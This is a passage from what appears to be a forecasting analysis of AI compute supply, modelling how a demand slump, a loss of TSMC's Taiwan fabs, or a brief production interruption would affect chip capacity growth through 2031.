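The damage to supply would come later. TSMC must approve most of the expansions for 2030 by about 2028, and after such a fall in demand it would probably delay them and leave finished fab shells without tools. If demand recovered in 2029, chipmakers could quickly bring idle lines back into use, but they would have less new capacity in 2030 and 2031 than in any of the three cases. A short fall in demand could therefore slow the growth of AI compute for several years.

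### A disruption in Taiwan

The three cases also assume that TSMC's fabs in Taiwan keep running. In a March 2026 interview, transcribed in *Dylan Patel*, Patel estimated that without those fabs, the industry could add perhaps 10 to 20 gigawatts of new AI compute a year at the end of the decade instead of hundreds, with Intel and Samsung supplying the chips. At Rubin's efficiency, that is about 20 million to 40 million H100e a year, roughly what the industry added in 2026. In the middle case, losing the fabs at the start of 2029 would mean the stock grew only 6% to 12% that year instead of doubling.

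Moving TSMC's engineers abroad would not quickly replace the fabs. The engineers would have to rebuild, in places such as Arizona, capacity that took decades to build, and the chipmaking tools they would need contain chips made in Taiwan. TSMC's existing Arizona fabs might add to Patel's estimate if they could still get parts and materials, but the company does nearly all its advanced packaging in Taiwan. South Korean memory makers could keep producing HBM, but there would be far fewer processors to pair it with.

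AI companies could continue to train and run models on chips already installed elsewhere, but with few replacements they would have to use old chips much longer. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Patel also argues that China would then have a more complete chip industry than the rest of the world, because it is trying to build every part of the supply chain at home.

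A shorter interruption, from an earthquake or a brief blockade, would do much less harm. If TSMC lost three months of production in 2028, the year's additions in the middle case would fall by about a quarter, and their growth would drop from 2.3-fold to 1.7-fold. Customers would feel the loss a few months later, once the chips already in packaging and testing ran out.
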